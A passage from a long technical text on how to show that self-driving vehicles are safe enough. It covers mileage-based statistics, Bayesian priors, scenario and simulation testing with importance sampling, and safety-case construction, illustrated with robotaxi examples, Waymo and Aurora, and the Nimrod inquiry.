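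Minor crashes are also harder to compare, because people often do not report them. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true rate could be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. A company that logs every scraped bumper and compares its total with police records will make its cars look worse than they are.

### The older limit on very reliable software

Aviation engineers met this problem before carmakers did. Regulators expect an airliner's flight system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, argues that no practical amount of testing could show this for software. By the zero-event formula, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer.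 With 10,000 computers running in parallel, it would still take 34 years, and the program could not be changed during that time.

Redundancy would reduce the testing needed only if the redundant programs failed independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can assume this. If two teams write separate programs for the same job, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both should fail together only once in ten billion hours. But an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found that separately written programs failed on the same difficult inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. Measuring how often two good programs fail together would take as much testing as redundancy was meant to avoid.

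The same objection applies to a car that uses cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. If the lidar also misses even 1% of the pedestrians the cameras miss, perhaps in heavy spray, both miss one in a million, 100 times as many.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer with no earlier opinion of a system has watched it run for *n* hours without a failure, they should put the chance of another *m* hours without one at *n* ÷ (*n* + *m*). When *m* equals *n*, the chance is one half, so such an observer should give a fleet that has just driven 272 million miles without a death only an even chance of driving the next 272 million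 without one.

At an average of 30 mph, the American road death rate is about one death per three million hours of driving. A target set at that rate is some 300 times less strict than the one for airliners. Testing before release cannot cover enough miles to show that a car meets it, but a large fleet in service can.

### What prior belief buys

Before a robotaxi's trial, the assessor has already seen its design, its test results and perhaps the record of an earlier model. Bayesian statistics lets the assessor include that knowledge. The assessor states a prior, which describes how likely each possible crash rate is before the trial, and then updates it with the trial's results.

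If the assessor starts by treating all rates as equally likely (a flat prior), the requirement is again 3.0 ÷ *r* miles. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, is also meant to represent having no particular opinion, but it gives more weight to rates near zero. It reduces the requirement for the same car to 1.92 ÷ *r*, or about 175 million miles instead of 272 million. Betschinske and colleagues prefer the flat prior unless the assessor has good reasons for another.

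Someone with real evidence may want to use a stronger prior, but it is hard to specify how likely they think every possible crash rate is. Researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only one statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% sure that this vehicle is at least ten times safer than the human average." The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the most pessimistic answer. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

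With that statement and a limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability at a rate of 0.11, the worst value the statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1.10, because vehicles that narrowly miss the limit are the hardest to catch. The odds that the vehicle is acceptable start at 9 to 1 and rise to 9 × exp(0.99 × 10⁻⁸ × *n*) after *n* miles without a death. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which the vehicle reaches after about 75 million miles, almost 200 million fewer than it would need without the prior belief.

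The obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the assessor's prior opinion. Someone who is 80% sure needs 157 million miles, and someone who is 95% sure needs none, because they already held the conclusion before any driving. Someone who is only 50% sure needs 297 million, which is more than the ordinary formula requires. A single death also raises the requirement from 75 million miles to at least 308 million, because a death is ten times as likely with the bad vehicle as with the good one.

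The method is still useful despite this objection, because regulators rely on judgment in any case, and a stated figure of 90% is easier to challenge than a general feeling that the engineers seem competent. But the figure needs support from evidence other than the miles, and it should be the regulator's own, because a company that has spent years on a vehicle will nearly always be 95% sure of its safety.

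### New software and new roads

Every calculation so far assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout the trial. But developers change their software often, sometimes to fix a fault that the trial revealed. On the strictest view, each new version starts again from zero miles, so a fleet of 100 cars updated every four weeks never drives more than about 1.7 million miles on any version.

Miles driven before an update should still count for something, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, but counting them all in full is too generous. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour considerably, and they found no standard method for deciding how much an earlier version's record should count. Suppose a company has driven 200 million miles without a death and then replaces part of its perception software. It needs another 72 million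 miles if the assessor gives the old ones full credit, or another 172 million if the assessor gives them half credit, and statistics alone cannot determine which is right.

Small risks also add up over many updates. If each update has a 1% chance of making the car seriously worse, and nobody notices when it does, then after a year of fortnightly updates there is a 23% chance that at least one has.

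After a fatal crash, a company will fix the cause and then has an incentive to argue that the death counts only against the old software, while the millions of good miles still count for the new. It cannot reasonably claim both. Repairs also do not always work. Waymo's recall over construction zones in June did not prevent the incident in November. The UN's approach deals with changing software partly through in-service monitoring, which Op den Camp and de Gelder describe as continuing throughout the system's life, including after over-the-air updates.

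Location causes a similar problem. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 the death rate per 100 million miles ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The zero-event trial for a vehicle that has to match the state average would take 637 million miles in Rhode Island and 188 million in New Mexico, so a company could avoid more than two thirds of the driving by choosing which state's average to be compared with.

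Suppose a company has driven 270 million miles in Phoenix and two million in Boston without a death. The combined record just about meets the requirement. The Boston miles alone only rule out rates above 150 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 250 times the Massachusetts average of 0.57. The Phoenix miles count as evidence for Boston only if the car handles snow, narrow streets and Boston drivers as well as it handles Arizona, and the total mileage doesn't show whether it does.

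A developer could deliberately test more where the risk is highest, then weight the results to match normal service. If a tenth of normal service is at night but half of the trial is, each night-time event counts as a fifth of an event. Researchers already use this technique, called importance sampling, in scenario tests. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody who had used it to shorten a road trial, mainly because routes differ in so many ways, from the shape of their junctions to the weather, that nobody has worked out the right weights.

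## Can simulation and staged tests replace miles?

A developer can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. On a test track, staff can push a dummy pedestrian out from behind a van every few minutes, and a computer can simulate thousands of such encounters in an hour. These runs are evidence about real roads only if the developer knows how often each situation occurs there and how closely the test resembles it. Scenario-based assessment is the usual method for determining both.

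### From traffic recordings to a risk figure

A scenario is a defined traffic situation, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. The International Organization for Standardization has a family of standards on the subject. ISO 34501 defines the terms, ISO 34502 sets out the overall method, ISO 34503 covers how to describe an ODD, and ISO 34504 covers how to sort scenarios into categories. In outline, the assessment goes like this:

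1. Engineers record ordinary traffic and cut the recordings into events. They add situations from accident records and from experts.
2. They describe each scenario by a few parameters, such as distance and speed.
3. They count how often the scenario occurs per mile (its exposure) and how often each combination of parameters occurs within it.
4. They test the vehicle across the range of parameters, mostly in simulation, to find the probability of a crash.
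5. They estimate how severe the crashes would be, multiply exposure by crash probability by severity, and add up the results for all scenarios.

Collecting enough events takes a lot of work, and most organisations record traffic in only one region or country. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two EU projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, that are building a common interface to the separate databases so that a developer can search them all for scenarios that fit its ODD.

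*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two parameters to describe a cut-in: the distance between the automated car and the car moving into its lane, and the difference in their speeds, both measured when the move starts. The paper estimates how often each combination occurs from 11,701 cut-ins in a public collection of traffic recordings, and calculates how hard the automated car would have to brake in each case. It leaves out cases that need almost no response and those that need harder braking than any human driver in the data managed.

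In an example with invented figures, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in front of a robotaxi, and the only parameter is the pedestrian's distance at that moment. In 94.9% of recorded cases the distance is more than 20 metres, and the simulated robotaxi never hits anyone. In 5% it is between 10 and 20 metres, and the robotaxi hits one pedestrian in 100. In the remaining 0.1% it is less than 10 metres, and the robotaxi hits half of them. The crash probability for the whole scenario is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

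The assessor does the same for two more scenarios. To estimate severity, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a method for analysing errors in AI-based driving software, recommends that developers use the change in speed during the collision, which crash statistics link to the likely injuries.

| Scenario | Times per 100 million miles | Crash probability | Crashes | Deaths per crash | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
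| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Car cuts in closely | 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 5 million | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 80 | | 0.29 |

The total is well below the American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, but the comparison is not yet fair because the American rate covers all driving and the table covers only three scenarios. The pedestrian scenario accounts for one crash in eight but more than two thirds of the deaths, so a developer who looked only at crashes would work on the wrong problem. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a maximum rate for each level of severity that no single scenario may exceed. With a limit of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, this robotaxi would fail on pedestrians however well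 it handled cut-ins. Such a rule would limit how far a developer could offset pedestrian deaths with gains in passenger safety, which a single total allows.

The exposure figures may be the weakest part of the table. If the engineers saw four pedestrians step out in 40,000 miles of recordings, the true average for that distance could plausibly be anything from about one to ten. The total would then lie between 0.14 and 0.60 deaths, and more simulation would not narrow that range. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (2019) showed this for a car following another at highway speed. More runs reduced the simulation error but not the error from limited traffic data. The upper bound on the crash probability was about 1.5 times as high when it allowed for the limited data as when it allowed only for simulation error.

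The recordings also usually come from human drivers. The exposure figures in a case study by de Gelder and colleagues came from experienced drivers on a set route. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), such figures have the weakness described in the last chapter, because exposure also depends on the automated system.

### Testing mostly the dangerous cases

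If a tester ran the pedestrian scenario 2,000 times in the proportions found on the road, nearly 1,900 runs would be easy ones, and the tester could expect two crashes. With importance sampling, introduced in the last chapter, the tester runs the dangerous cases more often and gives each result a weight:

weight = share of the case on the road ÷ share of the case in the test

Suppose the tester gives 900 runs to the closest distances, 900 to the middle ones and 200 to the far ones. The closest cases make up 0.1% of real encounters but 45% of the test, so each crash there counts as 1/450 of a crash. The middle cases make up 5% of real encounters and 45% of the test, so each crash there counts as 1/9. The tester can expect 450 crashes at the closest distances and nine at the middle ones. The weighted total is two crashes in 2,000 runs, or one in 1,000, which matches the true rate. The typical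 chance error is about 17% of the estimate, compared with about 70% for 2,000 runs of ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling would need 36,000 runs to reduce the error to 17%.

The method works badly if the tester is wrong about which cases are easy. Each far run has a weight of about 9.5, so one crash among those 200 would raise the estimate from one in 1,000 to nearly six in 1,000. If the tester had left the far cases out, the estimate would miss such crashes. The risk is real because automated cars do crash in easy conditions. In the companion paper on method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

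A whole journey through traffic has too many parameters to sort into bands, so researchers at the University of Michigan made the simulated traffic more dangerous instead (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). The other vehicles normally move as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them is more likely than a person to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network learned which vehicle should do this and when. Crashes are so rare that the network would have learned almost nothing from ordinary driving, so the researchers trained it only on moments when a crash was possible and discarded more than 99% of the simulated time steps.

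The first test used a simulated automated car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. In ordinary simulated traffic, the car crashed about once in six million runs, so estimating its crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs. In the adversarial traffic, it crashed about three times in 1,000 runs. The weighted estimate reached the same precision after an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. It also matched the results from ordinary traffic on crash type and severity.

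The researchers then ran a real car on two test tracks. The car used Autoware, an open-source ADS, and the other vehicles were simulated. The researchers calculated that testing in ordinary traffic would have needed more than 20 million runs on each track to estimate crashes as precisely as they did with 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. These speed-ups are for crashes of every kind, and measuring deaths would take longer. The experiments mainly varied the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, and left out conditions such as the weather.

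The Michigan group has since turned the method into a test that an independent body could run without access to a company's software. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), took about 3,500 simulated runs and 936 hours of computing. In the 2026 version, the car must first show 14 driving skills in set scenarios and then drive through simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues tested a newer version of Autoware, which had only six of the 14 skills. Autoware avoided every car that cut in, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where one crossed away from a marked crossing. In traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers in Michigan.

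A system this poor hardly needs a fast method, since ordinary simulation would have produced 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. Crashes are harder to find in commercial software. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving lorries, to test a commercial lorry's driving software. They simulated a vehicle cutting in and added errors to the software's estimate of that vehicle's position. The lorry never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors. By the zero-event formula, that shows only that it crashes in fewer than about one run in 670.

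Warner and colleagues then tried two programs that learn which errors cause collisions. One caused a crash in about 95% of 300 runs, but mostly by repeating one unlikely pattern of errors. The other searched for varied and more likely errors and caused nine crashes in 300 runs. In four of the nine, even the lorry's hardest braking could not have prevented the collision. Because the errors came from an assumed limit on sensor accuracy and not from measurements, neither figure is a crash rate for real roads. Searches like these are useful mainly for finding faults that engineers can fix.

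### When the simulation is wrong

Cameras and lidar are harder to simulate accurately than traffic. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of testing practice, said that reflections, shadows and surface materials are costly or difficult to reproduce. One also warned that a driving model can behave differently after developers shrink it to fit the car's computer. The engineers judged a simulator by its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be useless for testing whether the car sees a pedestrian.

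Credibility assessment means checking whether a simulator is good enough for a particular claim. The EU's type-approval rules divide credibility into five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measurements, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether trained people use it under a controlled process, and whether it suits the purpose. A later chapter covers the legal duty to prove these properties. Op den Camp and de Gelder would extend the check to the scenario database, the method of choosing test cases, and the dummies and measuring equipment on the track.

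The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in it and on a track. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 30 mph and stops in 11.2 metres, while the real car brakes at only 7 metres per second squared and stops in 12.8 metres. If a pedestrian is 12 metres away when braking starts, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the pedestrian at about 8 mph. After correcting the braking figure, the engineers should compare the simulator and the car on new tests, because agreement on the tests used for the correction is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

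Track time is expensive, so these comparisons cover only a small part of the range. Liu and colleagues had the resources to test only two of their 14 skills on the track, using a Tesla Model 3, which passed both. The Michigan set-up also used virtual traffic on the track, which tests a real car's steering, braking and delays but not whether its sensors would detect another vehicle in heavy rain.

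Simulated people must also behave realistically. In the Michigan simulator, each human driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles, and these lapses cause the crashes. With only human drivers, the simulator produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. But the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resembled real statistics, so some of the agreement may come from that adjustment. The match also cannot show how people behave around a car with nobody at the wheel.

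In simulations with adversarial traffic, a program rewarded for causing crashes may invent moves that no driver would make. One interviewee told Song and colleagues that critical scenarios generated by AI or optimisation can be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) proposes using real crash records to guide the simulation. This should help with ordinary kinds of crash, but not with kinds that only automated cars cause.

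### Situations nobody listed

A sum over scenarios leaves out any scenario that the engineers did not think of. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when no part is faulty, addresses this by sorting scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly, but they first have to find the unknown ones, often called "unknown unsafe". According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and running long fleet tests for these, and the developer must show that the remaining risk from them is acceptable.

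Simulated traffic can also expose some of them. During the Michigan tests, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. But a simulator can combine only what its makers put into it, so one without horses cannot show how a car behaves near a horse.

Coverage arguments are meant to show that the tests leave out little of importance. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the share of all possible scenario variations in the ODD that have been verified as safe. That share is hard to raise by testing alone. Ten values for each of two parameters give 100 combinations, but with ten parameters there are ten billion.

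Engineers therefore have to assume that a car that passes one test would also pass similar ones. Liu and colleagues treat each passed test as covering the cases around it, with a smaller area for harder cases, and count the tests needed to cover the whole range. For cut-ins, 36 cases were enough for what they call 95% confidence. That figure depends on their assumption that there is no chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case, which the tests did not check. The assumption is reasonable for brakes but less safe for a neural network, which can handle one case correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same.

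Statistics can roughly estimate how often a vehicle will meet a type of scenario that is missing from a database. In 1953 I. J. Good, building on work by Alan Turing, showed that the probability that the next observation is of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a database holds 100,000 events and 20 types appear only once, about one new event in 5,000 will be of a type not in the database. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new types will be, and it depends on how finely engineers divide events into types. It also assumes that the next event comes from the same roads as the earlier ones.

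Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods of shortening road trials, including scenario tests, and found that none could fully replace real driving. Simulation reduces the driving needed to look for known dangers, but developers still need to drive where the cars will operate to measure exposure, check the simulator and meet situations they had not imagined.

### How companies decide they have tested enough

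Song and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The interviews lasted about an hour. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees and one had ten or fewer. The interviewees ranged from testers to a managing director.

None of the interviewees described a pass mark for every system. One said their team checks results against requirements set before testing begins. Others look at performance and scenario coverage, or at whether the car still behaves as expected as mileage increases. One described releasing a system in phases, each with its own mileage target. Another treated official certification scenarios as the minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard. Two rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said time and resources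 can limit their testing. The interviewees could describe ways to enlarge a scenario collection or make a simulation more realistic, but none reported an established way to tell when either was good enough.

The study is small, and seven of its nine interviewees were existing contacts of the researchers. It records what engineers said about their work, and the researchers did not inspect any test results. No interviewee was based in the United States, where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla operate. Even so, the study's main finding is plausible, because the UN rules and the draft British principles contain no single numerical threshold for companies to adopt.

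Without a threshold, a company has to explain why its own mix of simulation, track tests and road miles is sufficient. One interviewee sets out this reasoning as a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence, but said the top-level claim, that the vehicle is "safe enough", remains difficult to resolve.

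## How does a safety case turn evidence into an argument, and how does it fail?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. European regulators once mainly expected companies to follow detailed codes. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes how they moved the responsibility to developers and operators, who now have to argue that their own systems are safe enough. A safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

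### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement and evidence as something that establishes facts we can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the two. For example, "the car stopped in time in 500 braking tests" is evidence for the claim "the car can stop before a crossing." The argument has to explain why tests on one car and track also apply to other cars of the same type on a wet street. People easily leave this step out because a long test report looks convincing without it.

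Context sets the circumstances in which a claim applies. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a case for SimLingo, a research system that drives and also takes instructions in ordinary language. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the context specifies that it runs in a simulator. Quoting the claim without that context would mislead the public. An assumption is something the author accepts without proof, and it needs to be stated so that others can question it.

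Most developers who draw their cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which arranges the argument as a tree. Rectangles hold the claims, or "goals". A parallelogram below a goal holds the strategy, the reasoning that divides the goal into smaller ones. Circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Arrows with black heads mean "supported by", and arrows with white heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a box marks an unfinished part. The diagram makes gaps easier to see, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is any good.

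### One claim in full

The robotaxi from the first chapter drives in one city, day and night, except in snow. Its safety case would need a branch on pedestrian crossings without traffic lights. With invented figures, the branch could look like this:

- Goal: The robotaxi gives way to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings in its ODD.
- Context: "Gives way" means that nobody on the crossing, or stepping onto it, has to stop, step back or hurry because of the car. The company accepts at most one failure in 10,000 encounters.
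- Assumption: People behave in front of this car as they do in front of any other.
- Strategy: Divide the task into noticing the person, deciding to give way and stopping, then add up the failure rates.
  - Sub-goal: The car notices the person early enough to stop. Evidence: 60,000 encounters recorded in the city and checked by staff, with no late detection.
  - Sub-goal: Having noticed the person, it decides to give way. Evidence: 150,000 simulated encounters in the proportions found on the road, with no wrong decision, and track tests that support the simulator.
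  - Sub-goal: Having decided, it stops before the crossing. Evidence: 150,000 logged stops with no overrun, and an analysis of brake faults.

The zero-event formula from the chapter on test miles gives an upper limit on the failure rate for each record with no failures. At 95% confidence, 60,000 encounters without a late detection mean a failure rate below 0.5 in 10,000. The other two records each give a limit of 0.2 in 10,000. The three limits add up to 0.9 in 10,000, which meets the company's criterion.

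The sum holds only if the car has no other way to fail. If a road crew paints a new crossing that is missing from the car's map, the simulated encounters would not have included it. The case therefore needs a claim that the three sub-goals cover every kind of failure, and evidence for that claim, such as a check of how quickly the company updates its map.

### Two doubts and a way to watch them

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, and the developer must either answer it or accept it as a remaining doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. In GSN, a rebutting defeater gives grounds for thinking that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater weakens the support for it. A video of the robotaxi driving past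 someone on a crossing would rebut the main claim above. The next two defeaters undercut that claim.

The first concerns wet nights, when people in dark clothing are hardest to see. Only 600 of the 60,000 recorded encounters took place on a wet night, and 600 encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in 200. If 3% of encounters in service happen on wet nights, a failure rate of one in 200 on those nights would add 1.5 failures per 10,000 encounters overall, more than the criterion allows for all conditions combined.

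The company responds by sending out 100 test cars with safety drivers. If each car meets ten pedestrians at crossings per night, the fleet needs 12 wet nights to collect 12,000 encounters. If none of them goes wrong, the wet-night limit falls to one in 4,000, and the total for the whole claim comes to just under one in 10,000. The company could instead keep the cars off the road on wet nights, which would be cheaper and would address the doubt by narrowing the claim.

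The second defeater challenges the assumption. Pedestrians may step out more boldly once they learn that the car always stops, or hesitate because they can't make eye contact with a driver. Evidence gathered before launch can't settle this, because hardly anyone in the city has encountered such a car. The company records this as a remaining doubt, starts with 20 cars, limits their speed near crossings and monitors how pedestrians behave.

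For that it needs a safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows whether a claim still holds in service. Here it is the share of encounters in which a pedestrian had to stop, step back or hurry. If the fleet has 50,000 encounters in its first months, a failure rate at the limit would produce about five failures. A fleet at that limit would have 12 or more failures in only about one in 180 such periods, so if the count is 12, the company should treat the claim as false, even if nobody has been hurt.

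The indicator omits encounters in which the car never detects the pedestrian, because the car does not log them. The company should therefore run a second, slower detection program over the stored video and compare the results with complaints from the public.

### What the standards require

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, first appeared in 2020 and makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics the case must cover, from the ODD and machine learning to maintenance and misuse, along with common mistakes in arguing about them. It also requires safety performance indicators and an independent assessment of the case. It sets no pass mark, minimum mileage or fixed set of driving tests. One company could accept one failure in 10,000 at crossings while another accepted one in 1,000, and both could conform if they justified their choices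 properly.

ISO 26262, the older international standard on functional safety, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic parts malfunction. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it is, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. The rating determines how strict the development work must be. For an ordinary car, engineers can often assume that the driver will catch a failure. A robotaxi has no driver, so they must assume much less control, and the ratings rise. In the crossing example, ISO 26262 governs the analysis of brake faults, while ISO 21448 covers a camera that has no fault but fails to pick out a dark coat.

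ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, brings these pieces together for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an overarching framework that extends ISO 26262 to vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback. ISO/TS 5083 works alongside ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI components and the quality of their training data.

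Following all these standards produces many documents but not an argument. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), from universities and companies that build automated lorries and shuttles, say that many in the car industry still treat the safety case as something to finish at the end. They cite Hobbs and colleagues, who think ISO 26262 can encourage this reading, whereas UL 4600 lends itself to building the product around the case. A team that collects evidence first will tend to write an argument that fits what it has. If it starts with the claim about wet nights instead, it finds out early that it has only 600 recordings.

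Assurance 2.0, developed by the British researcher Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby of SRI International, makes the reasoning stricter by allowing only five kinds of step. An author may make an abstract claim more specific, replace a claim with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate it from other claims, or support it with evidence. Each step needs a "side claim" that explains why it is valid, such as the claim that the car has no other way to fail. Authors must also look for defeaters, which are reasons they may be wrong.

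Assurance 2.0 also includes confirmation theory, a way to check whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. Suppose the company staged 50 pedestrian encounters on a track and the car handled them all. A car that fails once in 10,000 encounters would pass all 50 tests 99.5% of the time, and a car that fails ten times as often would still pass them all 95% of the time, so the tests hardly distinguish the two. The 60,000 clean recordings do, because a car that missed one person in 1,000 would almost never produce them.

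### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Waymo uses its framework to decide whether a release is ready. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises the framework as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria within several layers, and links each hazard to indicators it can measure. It then uses a "Case Credibility Assessment" to check whether the criteria are justified, the indicators suit them and the arguments hold. Until deployment, Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions. Its own *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring the cars afterwards to see whether they meet the figures on which Waymo based its approval.

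Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fails safely, improves continuously, is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy organisation. Each divides into further claims. Aurora also told investors what percentage of the case it had completed, a figure it called the Autonomy Readiness Measure.

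| | Waymo | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing published | A method for setting and reviewing criteria | A tree of claims |
| Notable strength | Reviews the argument as well as the evidence | Outsiders can look for missing topics |
| Not disclosed | The release documents, and what a car must achieve before Waymo removes the safety driver | The evidence under each claim and the thresholds it had to meet |

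The entry on Waymo's release documents comes from *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024), whose researchers had looked for published examples to guide their own releases. Both companies have commercial reasons for keeping the details private, and some of the details might help an attacker. But outsiders cannot look up either company's limit for pedestrians at crossings or check how it dealt with wet nights. Aurora's percentage also doesn't show how serious the gaps are, since a case can be 99% complete and still be missing the part that covers a fatal hazard.

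### What "sufficient" means

In a safety case, "safe" describes both the level of risk and the strength of the evidence. Suppose the criterion is at most one failure to give way in 10,000 encounters. A car that has failed three times in a million encounters has shown that it meets the criterion by a wide margin. A car that has never failed in 5,000 encounters has not shown this, because its record rules out only failure rates above six in 10,000.

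The risk also has to be acceptable at more than one scale. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a proposal for structuring these arguments, separates global acceptance criteria from scenario-based ones. Deaths per mile for the whole fleet is a global criterion, and the limit for crossings is a scenario-based one. Because of the unlisted situations described in the last chapter, the case also needs a separate argument that the risk from unknown scenarios is low. It then needs field data showing that incidents in service do not violate the criteria.

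Someone must judge whether the safety case as a whole is sufficient. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues report the usual test, which comes from Kelly: the authority accepts a case if it has no major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby set a higher standard, indefeasible confidence, which requires reviewers to be satisfied that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. This standard may be too high for a robotaxi, since the second defeater above is a case where new information could overturn the conclusion. The company can still state which doubts remain, who accepted them and what would make it stop operating.

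### Putting a number on confidence

The crossing argument now has four statistical limits, one each for noticing people on wet nights, noticing them at other times, deciding and stopping. Each limit has 95% confidence, but their 5% chances of being wrong can add up, as with the combined estimates in the chapter on test miles, so the company can claim only 80% confidence in the total. Raising that to 95% would require 98.75% confidence in each limit, which takes nearly 50% more encounters.

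That works because all four parts are statistical. Many claims in a safety case are not, such as the claim that a company's engineers are competent. Researchers have proposed several ways to include such claims. An expert can enter a degree of belief for each box and let a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, calculate the belief in the top claim. Another approach, which supporters call Baconian, counts how many defeaters the developer has eliminated, so a claim might score nine out of ten.

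NASA (2016) reviewed the proposals and found that their supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a proper test, and that the methods could also give implausible answers. For example, if a case has 200 independent claims with 99% confidence in each, multiplying gives 13% confidence in the whole. Deleting half of the claims raises the result to 37%, so the careless case scores almost three times as high as the thorough one. An author can similarly inflate the Baconian count by splitting one trivial doubt into five and eliminating them all.

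Chen and colleagues still list measuring confidence as an unsolved problem in Assurance 2.0. Numbers are useful for the parts of a case based on counts, where they can expose a small sample like the 600 wet-night recordings. A single confidence figure for the whole case adds little and may discourage a reviewer from reading the rest.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

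The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved therefore treated the case as a record of what they thought they already knew. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it handed the work over. The case missed the danger that fuel could reach a very hot air duct. In a later speech, in the UK Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said the project had produced a large amount of paper stating that the aircraft was safe when it was not.

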